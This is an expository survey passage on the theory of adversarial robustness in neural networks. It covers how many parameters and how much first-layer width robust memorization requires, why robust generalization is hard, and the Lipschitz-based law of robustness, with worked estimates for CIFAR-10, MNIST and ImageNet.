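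Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, removed both restrictions for attackers who can change every coordinate by up to μ, allowing any number of classes and any ρ below 1. For each training point, their construction uses a function that equals the point's label throughout the box of inputs an attacker can reach from it, then slopes down to zero by the edge of any other class's box. Suppose that on a line, a point with label 2 is at 0, a point with label 1 is at 2, and μ is 0.7. The function for the point at 0 equals 2 as far as 0.7, then falls to zero at 1.3, where the other box starts. The network computes these functions one after another and outputs the largest value. As ρ approaches 1, the functions have less room to fall to zero, so the weights grow without limit.

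The construction has (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 1.84 billion. The network would be 9,217 units wide and have 100,001 layers. Almost all possible connections between these layers have a weight of zero. Yu and colleagues don't count zero weights, and neither do Vardi and colleagues or Li and colleagues. Kim and colleagues count every weight, including zeros, as is usual in practice. Counted that way, the number of parameters grows like nd² instead of nd, and the CIFAR-10 network would have up to 8.5 trillion. Because the two counts differ, an upper bound on one can't be compared directly with a lower bound on the other.

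Yu and colleagues also found that although a network with a single hidden layer of n units can memorize any n points, memorizing some datasets robustly takes more than n units. A wide enough single layer can robustly memorize any dataset.

### How narrow a robust network can be

Yu and colleagues proved that a network narrower than d can't robustly memorize every dataset at every ρ below 1, however deep it is. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, asked how narrow it can be if the balls are smaller. They divide the radius by the full distance between the classes instead of half of it, so their ratio is ρ/2. Converted to ρ, and with distance measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, their two main results for a network of width k are:

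- If ρ ≤ (0.15/√d) · n^(−2/(k−6)), a network of width k can robustly memorize any n points. This holds for k from 7 to d + 5.
- If ρ > 4,832 · n^(−2/k), there is a dataset of n points that no network of width k can robustly memorize, at any depth. This holds for k below d.

Both results come from analyzing how the first layer transforms the balls. A first layer with k units maps the d-dimensional input linearly to k dimensions, and the network can fit the data robustly only if balls from different classes do not overlap after this map.

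Egosi and colleagues prove the positive result using a random projection. Projecting to k dimensions typically multiplies distances by about √(k/d) and leaves the radius of each ball unchanged. The chance that a given pair of points ends up closer than a fraction t of the typical distance is roughly t^k, and there are about n² pairs. If n² · t^k is below 1, some projection keeps all pairs at least that far apart, so t can be about n^(−2/k), which gives the exponent in the theorem. The existing theory of random projections was not quite sufficient, because a map can preserve the distances between points while stretching the balls around them until they overlap. Egosi and colleagues therefore prove a version that also keeps the balls from overlapping.

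The negative result uses two classes placed on concentric spheres, densely enough that every linear map to k dimensions makes some pair of balls from different classes overlap.

For a fixed ρ small enough for the positive result to apply, the two bounds require the width k to grow like log n, so squaring the number of training points only about doubles the required width. If the width stays constant as the dataset grows, the radius at which every dataset can be fit robustly must shrink.

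The constants make the lower bound very weak at realistic dataset sizes. For n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.5, the condition becomes k < 2 ln(50,000)/ln(9,664), which is about 2.36, so the theorem excludes only widths of one and two. Even with ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it would exclude only widths up to three.

At CIFAR-10 size, the upper bound guarantees that 28 units are enough for ρ = 0.001, but it covers no ρ above about 0.0027. A sharper form of the bound reaches about 0.15 when the width is close to d. Egosi and colleagues also show that d + 6 units are enough for every ρ below 1, which left open the case of moderate ρ in networks narrower than the input.

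### The width of the first layer

Kim and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) units. Their proof is short, and is simplest when n = d + 1.

The dataset consists of the origin, with label 2, and the d standard basis vectors, with label 1. The classes are distance 1 apart, so the robustness radius is ρ/2. The dataset is easy to fit without robustness, because the coordinates sum to 0 at the origin and to 1 at every other point.

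1. Let the first layer have m units, fewer than d. Moving the input in certain directions then leaves all m weighted sums unchanged. These directions form a flat space through the origin, called the null space, with at least d − m dimensions.
2. If two inputs differ by a vector in the null space, the network gives them the same label. No point in the origin's ball may therefore differ by such a vector from a point in any other ball.
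3. The differences between points in the origin's ball and points in the ball around one of the other training points fill a ball of radius ρ around that other point. (The two radii of ρ/2 add up.) Each of the d points with label 1 must therefore be at least ρ away from the null space.
4. If the null space has exactly d − m dimensions, the squared distances from these d points to it always add up to m, whichever way it is tilted. At least one of them is therefore m/d or less. (A larger null space only makes the distances smaller.)
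5. It follows that ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²d.

In three dimensions, a single unit can add the first two coordinates and subtract the third. Its null space is then a plane at a distance of 1/√3, or about 0.58, from each of the three points. No other weights increase the smallest of the three distances, so one unit isn't enough once ρ exceeds 1/√3.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, min(n − 1, d) is 3,072. At ρ = 0.5 the worst-case width is a quarter of that, 768, which is far above the widths of one and two that Egosi and colleagues' theorem excludes. The two theorems don't conflict, because a width of about log n is enough when ρ is below 1/√d, and in that range Kim and colleagues' bound is at most one unit.

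The requirement is stricter when the attacker can change every coordinate by up to μ. Kim and colleagues show that, for any ρ above 1/2, some datasets require the full min(n − 1, d) units, which is 3,072 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

### Parameter counts across the range of ρ

Each first-layer unit has d incoming weights, so a lower bound on width implies a lower bound on the number of parameters, if weights equal to zero are counted. At ρ = 0.5, a first layer of 768 units has 2.4 million weights, about 190 times the 12,400 parameters given by the √(nd) bound. For most values of ρ, the first layer therefore accounts for most of the parameters that robustness is known to require.

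Kim and colleagues also give upper bounds for three ranges of ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors and the d weights that connect to the input.

When ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters are enough, the same as without robustness. For CIFAR-10, this limit on ρ is about 0.00000007. The network projects the data to about log n dimensions and divides that space into a grid, positioned so that each ball fits inside one cell and no cell contains balls from two classes. It then numbers the cells and memorizes their labels using the method of Vardi and colleagues.

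For ρ between that value and 1/(5√d), which is about 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, the bound is n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2). Some balls in this range cross the walls between cells, so the network memorizes the points in groups and shifts the grid for each group to keep that group's balls away from the walls. The network still makes mistakes in thin bands around the walls, and balls in the other groups may cross these bands. The bands can be made arbitrarily thin, but the theorem guarantees only that a random point in a ball is very unlikely to land in one. An attacker could search for the bands, so the result is a guarantee against noise more than against adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues show that the mistakes disappear if the network may also use units whose output jumps between two values.

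For larger ρ, the bound is n · d² · ρ⁴ and the guarantee is again exact. Keeping the balls apart takes about ρ²d dimensions, so each layer is about that wide and has about ρ⁴d² weights. The number of layers grows with n.

The table shows the bounds at CIFAR-10 size. The minimum widths are exact, but the upper bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| ρ | Minimum first-layer width, worst case | Weights in a layer of that width | Upper bound on parameters |
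|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 3,072 | 12 thousand |
| 0.1 | 31 | 95 thousand | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
| 0.9 | 2,489 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

When n is larger than d, the worst-case width is known up to logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters still differ by a factor of about nρ² at moderate and large ρ, which is 12,500 for n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.5. The lower bound comes mainly from the parameters in the first layer, while the construction behind the upper bound uses a layer of similar size roughly once for each training point. It is unclear whether a network could reuse its layers more efficiently.

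Kim and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, for datasets whose input dimension d is comparable to or larger than the number of examples n. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have far more images than pixel values per image, so the result does not cover them. The number of parameters needed to robustly memorize such datasets was still an open problem when the paper appeared in late 2025.

### Real images and trained networks

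All these lower bounds concern the worst possible dataset. Real images may be much easier to fit robustly, partly because their classes may be far apart. According to Li and colleagues, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that different classes in real datasets tend to be well separated, and that the usual perturbation budgets are often much smaller than the distance between them, so ρ is often well below 1. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, ρ reaches 0.5 only if two training images from different classes differ by no more than 32/255 in each of their 3,072 values.

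Yang and colleagues inferred that robust classifiers exist for such data and that the shortcomings of adversarial training lie in the algorithms. Li and colleagues objected that these classifiers may be too complicated for a network of reasonable size, particularly for unseen images, where the size required can grow exponentially with d. The ratio is also a crude summary of a dataset, because the closest pair of differently labelled images determines it. One mislabelled near-duplicate would push ρ towards 1 without making the other images harder to fit.

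Trained networks fit CIFAR-10 robustly with far fewer parameters than the general constructions use. The widest CIFAR-10 network that Ding and colleagues trained has about six million parameters, compared with 1.84 billion in Yu and colleagues' construction. It reaches 90.3% accuracy on training images under 10-step PGD. This falls short of robust memorization, which allows no errors under any perturbation within the radius.

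Convolutional networks also easily meet the lower bound on first-layer width. A convolution with 16 channels on a 32×32 colour image outputs 16,384 values, well above the 3,072 that even the strictest bound requires, using only 432 weights, which it reuses at every position. Any ordinary WideResNet is therefore wide enough to satisfy the bound, so the theorem is not a direct reason to increase the widening factor.

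Finally, the theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can robustly memorize a given dataset is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The much larger network they construct is easy to compute because its weights follow directly from the training points. Extra parameters may therefore make a robust solution easier to find even when a smaller network could represent one, as in Ye and colleagues' pruning experiment on MNIST.

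## How large a network must be to stay robust on unseen data

A network can correctly classify every point in the ball around each training image and still be easy to fool on new images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe how to build such a classifier from an ordinary network that is accurate on clean images but vulnerable to attack. Inside the ball around each training image, they replace the network's answer with the correct label. The resulting classifier makes no errors on perturbed training images and remains accurate on clean test images. However, a new image almost always lies outside these balls, so an attacker can fool the classifier there as easily as before. The change adds about nd parameters, roughly as many as Li and colleagues' construction for robust memorization uses.

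On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks can fit perturbed training images almost perfectly and still do much worse on perturbed test images. Li and Li trained 34-layer WideResNets against PGD with widening factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64.2% to 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a WideResNet that also fitted its perturbed training images almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under PGD. Theorists have offered two main explanations for the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, which are that the networks are too small or that the datasets are too small.

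### A task that defeats every linear classifier

The case for larger networks begins with *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs tasks that are easy for a simple classifier until an attacker intervenes. In one task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers. Each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.5. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they output the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers.

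Suppose d is 40,000. The sign of the sum of all the numbers predicts the label y accurately. Each number times y averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the sum times y averages 800, with a standard deviation of about 200. The sign is wrong for only about 3 inputs in 100,000. Random noise makes little difference. If every number shifts by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the shifts mostly cancel and the error rate rises to about 6 in 100,000.

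An attacker who moves every number 0.5 away from the label changes the sum by 20,000, far more than its average of 800. Choosing other weights doesn't help, because the attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the total size of the weights, while the score averages at most 0.02 times that total. A classifier that uses only one of the numbers resists the attack, since a change of 0.5 can't reverse the sign of 1 or −1, but it is right only 51% of the time. Adding up 101 numbers raises clean accuracy to about 58% but lowers accuracy under attack to less than 1 in 100,000. Nakkiran proves that every sum with weights of 0 or 1 faces this kind of trade-off, and that no linear classifier can reduce its error under attack below a fixed minimum, about 11% for shifts of up to 0.5.

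A slightly more complex classifier succeeds by rounding each number to −1 or 1 before adding. The attacker can lower a 1 only to 0.5, which rounds back to 1, so the error rate under attack stays at 3 in 100,000. A ReLU network can do this rounding with two units per number, because max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 1 equals 1 when x is at least 0.5 and −1 when x is at most −0.5. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network has filters that do similar thresholding.

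Rounding is a simple remedy that works only because the inputs are binary, so Nakkiran gives a second task in which robustness requires a far more complex classifier. The input is a string of random bits followed by one extra number. A randomly chosen function g assigns each possible string a label of 0 or 1. The extra number is 0.1 times the label, so a classifier can read the answer directly from it. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. Since g has no pattern, this requires something like a table with an entry for every string, or about 10^30 entries for 100 bits.

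### An exponential lower bound for well-separated classes

Nakkiran's second task relies on a feature that the attacker can erase. Li and colleagues used the same idea to prove a lower bound for data that should be easy to classify because the classes are well apart and a flat surface separates them. The flat surface matters because some well-separated classes require a network exponentially large in d even without an attacker. With such a surface, a linear classifier is enough for clean data, and an efficient algorithm can learn one from a number of examples proportional to d.

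Their theorem shows that classifying such data robustly can still require a network exponentially large in d, however small the attacker's radius is compared with the distance s between the classes. Let every coordinate lie between 0 and 1. The proof for an attacker who can change every coordinate goes as follows.

1. Place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with 1/s positions along each. This gives (1/s)^(d−1) points. Set the last coordinate, the height, to 0.5 for all of them.
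2. Label each point plus or minus, in any pattern. Raise the plus points and lower the minus points by an amount smaller than the attacker's budget.
3. The flat surface at height 0.5 now separates the classes. Any two points still differ by at least s in one of the other coordinates, so the classes are well apart.
4. The attacker can return every point to height 0.5, where the height no longer reveals its label. A robust classifier must therefore get the label right from the grid position alone.
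5. The pattern was arbitrary. If networks with P parameters could handle every pattern, a single network with about P³ parameters could imitate all of them, and its VC dimension would be at least the number of grid points. By the same limit as for memorization, that dimension is at most about (P³)², so P⁶ must be at least about (1/s)^(d−1).

With s = 0.1 and three coordinates, the grid has 100 points. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it has 10^3,071, and P must be at least about 10^512. Allowing the classifier to mislabel a tenth of the grid barely lowers this requirement, because a counting argument shows that its VC dimension must still be at least a twentieth of the number of grid points. The bound also applies to other architectures, as long as their VC dimension grows no faster than some power of their parameter count.

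### Data with few degrees of freedom

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. Almost every random setting of 3,072 pixel values, for example, looks like static. Researchers often assume that images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with a much smaller number of dimensions, k.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates k from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like r^k, so the growth rate gives k. The estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 13, using the three nearest neighbours, to 26, using twenty. They range from 7 to 13 for MNIST and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The method gave sensible answers on artificial images whose dimension had a known upper limit, but it assumes that images are evenly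 spread within small neighbourhoods, which may not be true of photographs.

For data on such a manifold, Li and colleagues proved an upper bound that is exponential mainly in k instead of d. They start from a smooth function that compares an input's distances to the two classes, then approximate it with a network only along the manifold. The exponent is proportional to k log d, so the bound still depends on d.

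The table gives their bounds for d = 3,072, k = 26, s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, with logarithmic factors ignored and all unknown constants set to 1. A distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them to be three to seven times the usual budgets.

| Task | Bound on parameters | Value |
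|---|---|---|
| Fit the balls around 50,000 training points | at most nd | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Unseen data, worst linearly separable case | at least (1/s)^((d−1)/6) | 10^512 |
| Unseen data, any well-separated classes | at most (2/(s(1−ρ)))^d | 10^4,900 |
| Unseen data on a manifold | at most (2√d/(s(1−ρ)))^(k log d) | 10^700 |
| Unseen data on a manifold, worst case | at least (√k/(s√d))^(k/2) | below 1 |

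Replacing d with k removes thousands of digits from the upper bound, but a network with 10^700 parameters is still impossible to build. The lower bound for manifolds doesn't rule out any network size at these values, so the theorems are compatible with both a small robust classifier for CIFAR-10 and an impossibly large one. The manifold upper bound also covers only attackers who turn one point on the manifold into another. Standard attacks change pixels freely, and the result usually isn't an image that a camera could have taken.

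### Too little data as a rival explanation

Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of networks, not from the training algorithms. Their lower bound is weak evidence for this on CIFAR-10 because it relies on a grid of points whose labels follow no pattern, while similar photographs usually belong to the same class. Too little data would also cause failure on the grid. The labels of some points give no information about the others, so even a network of unlimited size would need exponentially many examples.

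*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that if a finite set of classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find one, given unlimited computing time, grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. For networks with P parameters stored at a fixed precision, that logarithm is proportional to P. So if a moderately sized network can be robust on a task, learning a robust classifier for that task can't require exponentially many examples.

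Training data can still be too scarce even when model size is not an obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues show this with two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, whose coordinates are about 1 in size. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise of order d^(1/4) in each coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. A linear classifier that uses a single example as its weights is 99% accurate on clean data, because the noise largely cancels over many coordinates.

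The same classifier is fragile because its weights are mostly noise. Shifting each coordinate by ε changes the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise increases that sum without helping to separate the classes. Averaging the weights over n examples divides the noise by √n, so robustness requires about ε²√d examples. No learning method can do much better. With too few examples, the best estimate of θ has coordinates smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other. The learner then can't use the training data to tell the classes apart, and error rises to about one half. A larger network wouldn't help, because a robust classifier for this task needs only d weights.

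This extra need for data depends on the distribution. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Both kinds of learning need a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, which is about d for linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with this because their task is unusually easy without an attacker. Ordinary learning takes one example there instead of about d, and robust learning takes about √d.

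The guarantees in both 2026 papers are for a majority vote among many classifiers trained on random parts of the data, not for plain adversarial training. For some families of classifiers, choosing a single member that fits the whole ball around every training example can fail however many examples there are. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that the majority vote may act as extra capacity, which would make it hard to attribute the improvement to data alone.

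The form of the network also affects how much data it needs. Schmidt and colleagues found that, in a general version of Nakkiran's first task, linear classifiers need many examples to become robust, while one example is enough if the inputs are rounded first. Building thresholds into an MNIST network also reduced the number of images it needed, although the fixed thresholds lowered its capacity. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference.

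### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Near-perfect robust accuracy on training images doesn't prove that a network is large enough, since Li and Li's patched classifier also achieves it. A more informative experiment is to add training images while keeping the network fixed. If the network only lacked data, robust training accuracy should stay high and robust test accuracy should rise towards it. If the network is too small to represent a robust rule, it will eventually be unable to memorize all the images. Training accuracy should then fall until it meets test accuracy at a low level, and a larger network trained on the same enlarged dataset should do better.

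If a larger network is no more robust, the training method may be the cause. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) studies clustered data on which a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent generalizes well but isn't robust, even though a much more robust network of the same type exists. Replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it makes the trained network robust.

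Experiments with artificially generated images give some support both to the view that data is too scarce and to the view that networks are too small. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly 60 points without generated images and shrank as their number grew, which fits a shortage of data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used training methods that guarantee robustness, and generated images removed most of the gap in four architectures. The best guaranteed test accuracy at ε = 8/255 was still 41.78%. Because the remaining gap was small, most of the remaining errors must also occur on training images, so overfitting can't explain them. The networks could be too small, but the constraints that make their robustness provable could also cause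 these errors.

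## Lipschitz constants and the parameter cost of a smooth fit

Li and colleagues' bounds for unseen images are too far apart to determine how large a robust network must be. Researchers have found a tighter relation by limiting how steep the network's function is anywhere, instead of requiring correct labels in a ball around each image. The function's maximum steepness is its Lipschitz constant, written L in this section (L does not mean the loss here). Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data with a small L requires about nd parameters, roughly d times as many as fitting the data without that limit.

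### From slope to guaranteed radius

For a classifier with a single score, the score's distance from zero divided by L is a radius within which the answer can't change. With several classes, the margin, which is the gap between the top score and the runner-up, takes the place of that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for perturbations measured by Euclidean length:

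guaranteed radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because an attacker can change two scores at once. If the input moves by r, the vector of scores moves by at most Lr. The attacker can therefore narrow the gap between the top score and the runner-up by at most √2 · Lr, by lowering the first and raising the second by Lr/√2 each. With scores of 2.4 and 1.0 and L = 2, the margin is 1.4 and the guaranteed radius is about 0.5. The guarantee covers only stability, so a wrong prediction with a large margin stays wrong throughout the ball.

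Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. L is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the output is fixed. The theorems below fix it by having the network output a single number that should match a label of +1 or −1. An output that matches its label must change by 1 before its sign can flip, so the guaranteed radius is 1/L.

### One neuron for each training point

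In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered networks with a single layer of m neurons, whose outputs the network adds up with weights. Their training data has no pattern to learn. It consists of n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a label of +1 or −1 decided by a coin flip. They conjectured that any such network that fits all n labels has

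L ≥ c · √(n/m)

for some constant c. Fitting the labels with no concern for smoothness takes only about n/d neurons, and L is then at least of order √d. Keeping L constant as the data grows takes about n neurons, or one for each training point.

With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to build. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so each point xᵢ can have a small cap of the sphere to itself. The function 10 · max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 outside its cap, and its slope never exceeds 10. The sum of n of these functions, each with the sign of its point's label, fits the data with L at most 10. If the conjecture is right, no fit this smooth can use many fewer neurons.

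Bubeck and colleagues proved special cases, including datasets with about as many points as dimensions. They also trained networks on n = 10,000 random points, with the dimension d between 10 and 5,000. The steepest slope they found stayed roughly constant as d grew when the network had 10,000 neurons, but grew in proportion to √d when it had 10n/d neurons. They checked the slope at only 1,000 random inputs, so the true Lipschitz constants may be higher.

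### The law for networks of any shape

Each neuron in such a network has about d weights, so P is about md and √(n/m) is the same as √(nd/P). Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound of this form for almost any type of network, including deep and convolutional ones:

L ≥ √(nd/P), up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

They assume that the inputs are spread out in a certain way, that the labels contain noise, and that the weights aren't extremely large.

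The condition on the inputs is isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are almost constant across the data. More exactly, for any function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its value at a random input differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant that is about 1 in simple cases. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere satisfy this. Each coordinate is typically only about 1/√d in size, so a function that follows one coordinate with slope 1 barely changes from point to point. With c = 1, d = 3,072 and L = 1, the chance of a deviation of 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. With L = 10, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't restrict deviations of that size.

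The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips and the network has to match them exactly.

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Its average is a single number, so at least one of the labels +1 and −1 is a distance of 1 or more from it. Suppose this label is +1.
2. About n/2 training points have the label +1, and the function has to equal +1 at all of them. By isoperimetry, the chance of this is about exp(−d/(2L²)) at each point. The points are independent, so the chance for all of them is about exp(−nd/(4L²)).
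3. Training chooses the weights after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every function the network can represent. Lay a fine grid over the possible weights. If the grid has 1,000 values for each weight, it contains 1,000^P functions, which is about exp(6.9P).
4. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most exp(6.9P − nd/(4L²)). This is tiny unless 6.9P is at least about nd/(4L²). Solving for L gives L ≥ 0.19 · √(nd/P).

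Step 3 requires bounded weights, because a grid over an unlimited range would have infinitely many points. The size of the weights affects the result only logarithmically, so they may be as large as some power of n and d. The law fails if the weights are unbounded, because one real number with enough digits can pick out any entry in an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this to build a three-layer network, with a very contrived activation function, that violates the law with a single adjustable parameter. Vardi and colleagues' memorizing network also depends on numbers with very many digits, so the law in this simple form doesn't apply to it.

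Real labels are partly predictable, so the general proof treats each one as a predictable part plus noise instead of a coin flip. No function can predict the noise on a new point. If a network's mean squared error on the training data is lower than the variance of the noise, the network must have memorized some of that noise, so its outputs correlate with the noise. A smooth function is almost constant across the inputs, and a constant has almost no correlation with noise because the positive and negative errors cancel. The argument then continues as before. The theorem would be false without noise, because a tiny network could smoothly fit any number of images if the label were a slowly varying function of one pixel.

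The law can't be improved much. Storing every training point and its label takes n(d + 1) numbers, and placing a smooth bump at each point then fits the data with a constant L. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points to P/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √(nd/P), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor, which matches the bound.

The counting argument for robust memorization gave a much smaller minimum, √(nd), because it allowed weights of any size and networks of any depth. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke first obtain a law of √(nd/(DP)), which seems to favour putting parameters into depth. The D almost disappears if the usual layer-by-layer upper bound on L isn't exponentially large, and they know of no network that benefits from the D.

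### Estimates for CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table sets the constant and the logarithmic factors to 1.

| Parameters | √(nd/P) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 2.4 million | 8 |
| 9.6 million | 4 |
| 38.4 million | 2 |
| 153.6 million | 1 |

Each time P quadruples, the bound halves. WRN-34-10, with about 46 million parameters, has a bound of 1.8.

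These figures are a rule of thumb, because the proven constants are far weaker. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) gives explicit constants that divide √(nd/P) by at least 512. Even at 50,000 parameters, the proven bound is only about 0.1. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so any function that equals +1 at one and −1 at the other already has L of at least 1.4. At the size of CIFAR-10, the theorem therefore excludes nothing of practical interest, but it is useful for showing how the requirement grows with n and d.

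The choice of d matters just as much. Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold for images if d is replaced by a smaller effective dimension, close to that of the manifold on which the images lie. They can prove this for some curved surfaces. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension for CIFAR-10 is 26, which would reduce nd from 154 million to 1.3 million. WRN-34-10 has 35 times that many parameters. Such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small sphere of radius r behaves as though its dimension were 1/r² times as large.

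For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which implies a requirement of one to ten million parameters. They compared this with Mądry and colleagues' series of networks, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly three million. The prediction is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The jump is also a poor test of the law because it marks the size at which training stopped collapsing, and Ye and colleagues' pruned network shows that training can collapse for reasons other than too few parameters.

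They estimated that ImageNet would require 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and one billion, so they suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because the networks were too small. The estimate assumes 14 million images, the full ImageNet collection, and an effective dimension in the thousands. With the usual 1.2 million training images and 43 dimensions, the highest estimate from Pope and colleagues, nd is only about 52 million, close to the number of parameters in WRN-34-10.

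The law also uses Euclidean distance instead of a limit on each pixel, and it relates training error to L, while the experiments report robust accuracy on test images. L is the steepest slope anywhere, but a function that fits the data with very narrow spikes can have an exponentially small average squared slope. The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Early stopping can end training before the error falls that far, so a smaller network can stay smooth without contradicting the law.

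### Weaker assumptions about the data

Nobody knows whether real images satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assumed only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and proved that L is at least of order √(n/P). The factor d disappears because of step 2 in the proof, where isoperimetry keeps a smooth function's values within about L/√d of their average. Without it, they need only stay within about L. A function can then reach both labels much more easily, so the argument no longer excludes a smooth fit with about n parameters.

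Peter studied an intermediate condition, in which large deviations are rare but not as rare as isoperimetry requires. An example is inputs whose coordinates follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if P is at most a moderate multiple of n. For larger networks it weakens to about n√d/P, and Peter constructed data for which no better bound is possible when P is very large.

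The table gives the number of parameters at which each bound on L falls to 1 for CIFAR-10, again without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the inputs | Bound on L | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry, d = 3,072 | √(nd/P) | 154 million |
| Isoperimetry, effective d = 26 | √(nd/P) | 1.3 million |
| Peter's weaker condition, d = 3,072 | n√d/P | 2.8 million |
| Any bounded inputs | √(n/P) | 50,000 |

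The assumptions therefore change the answer by a factor of about 3,000. Wu and colleagues point out that a network with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which agrees better with the lower figures.

Wu and colleagues also proved that L is at least of order n^(1/d) for any model, however many parameters it has. As points fill a bounded region, some come very close together while their noisy labels differ, so a function that fits both labels has to be steep. The bound hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 1.004 with d = 3,072 and 1.5 with d = 26. They conclude that very large datasets can hurt robustness, but the result applies only to a model that fits the noise in its labels. More data may still help a model that averages the noise out.

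### Two-layer networks with unlimited weights

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem proved the two-layer conjecture only for weights of limited size. The original conjecture had no such limit, and the three-layer counterexample left it unclear whether two layers would behave differently. In July 2026, Shmalo, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight pieces, apart from one logarithmic factor:

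L ≥ c · √(n / (m · log(Cmnd))), where c and C are constants.

Shmalo lays the grid over the functions because a finite grid over the weights can't work here. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one leaves the function unchanged, so the weights can grow without limit. Each ReLU neuron makes the function bend along one flat surface, where the slope jumps by a fixed amount. Neurons that bend along different surfaces can't cancel each other's jumps. If the slope always lies between −L and L, it can't jump by more than 2L, so a small L keeps every bend small, whatever the weights are. A finite grid can therefore cover the range of possible bends.

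Smooth activations have no such bends. The same argument fails for them because two neurons with very large weights of opposite sign can almost cancel, leaving a function with a small Lipschitz constant. The conjecture is still open for these activations at most widths.

### Classifiers and unseen data

A classifier's final output is a class, which changes abruptly at a boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, March 2026) replaces L with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. It proves that, under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy labels has a class stability of at most about √(P/(nd)) when P is at least n. For CIFAR-10, this limit is about 0.02 at 50,000 parameters and 1 at 154 million. The result is stronger than the original law in one respect,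 because class stability describes typical inputs, while L may reflect a single steep spot.

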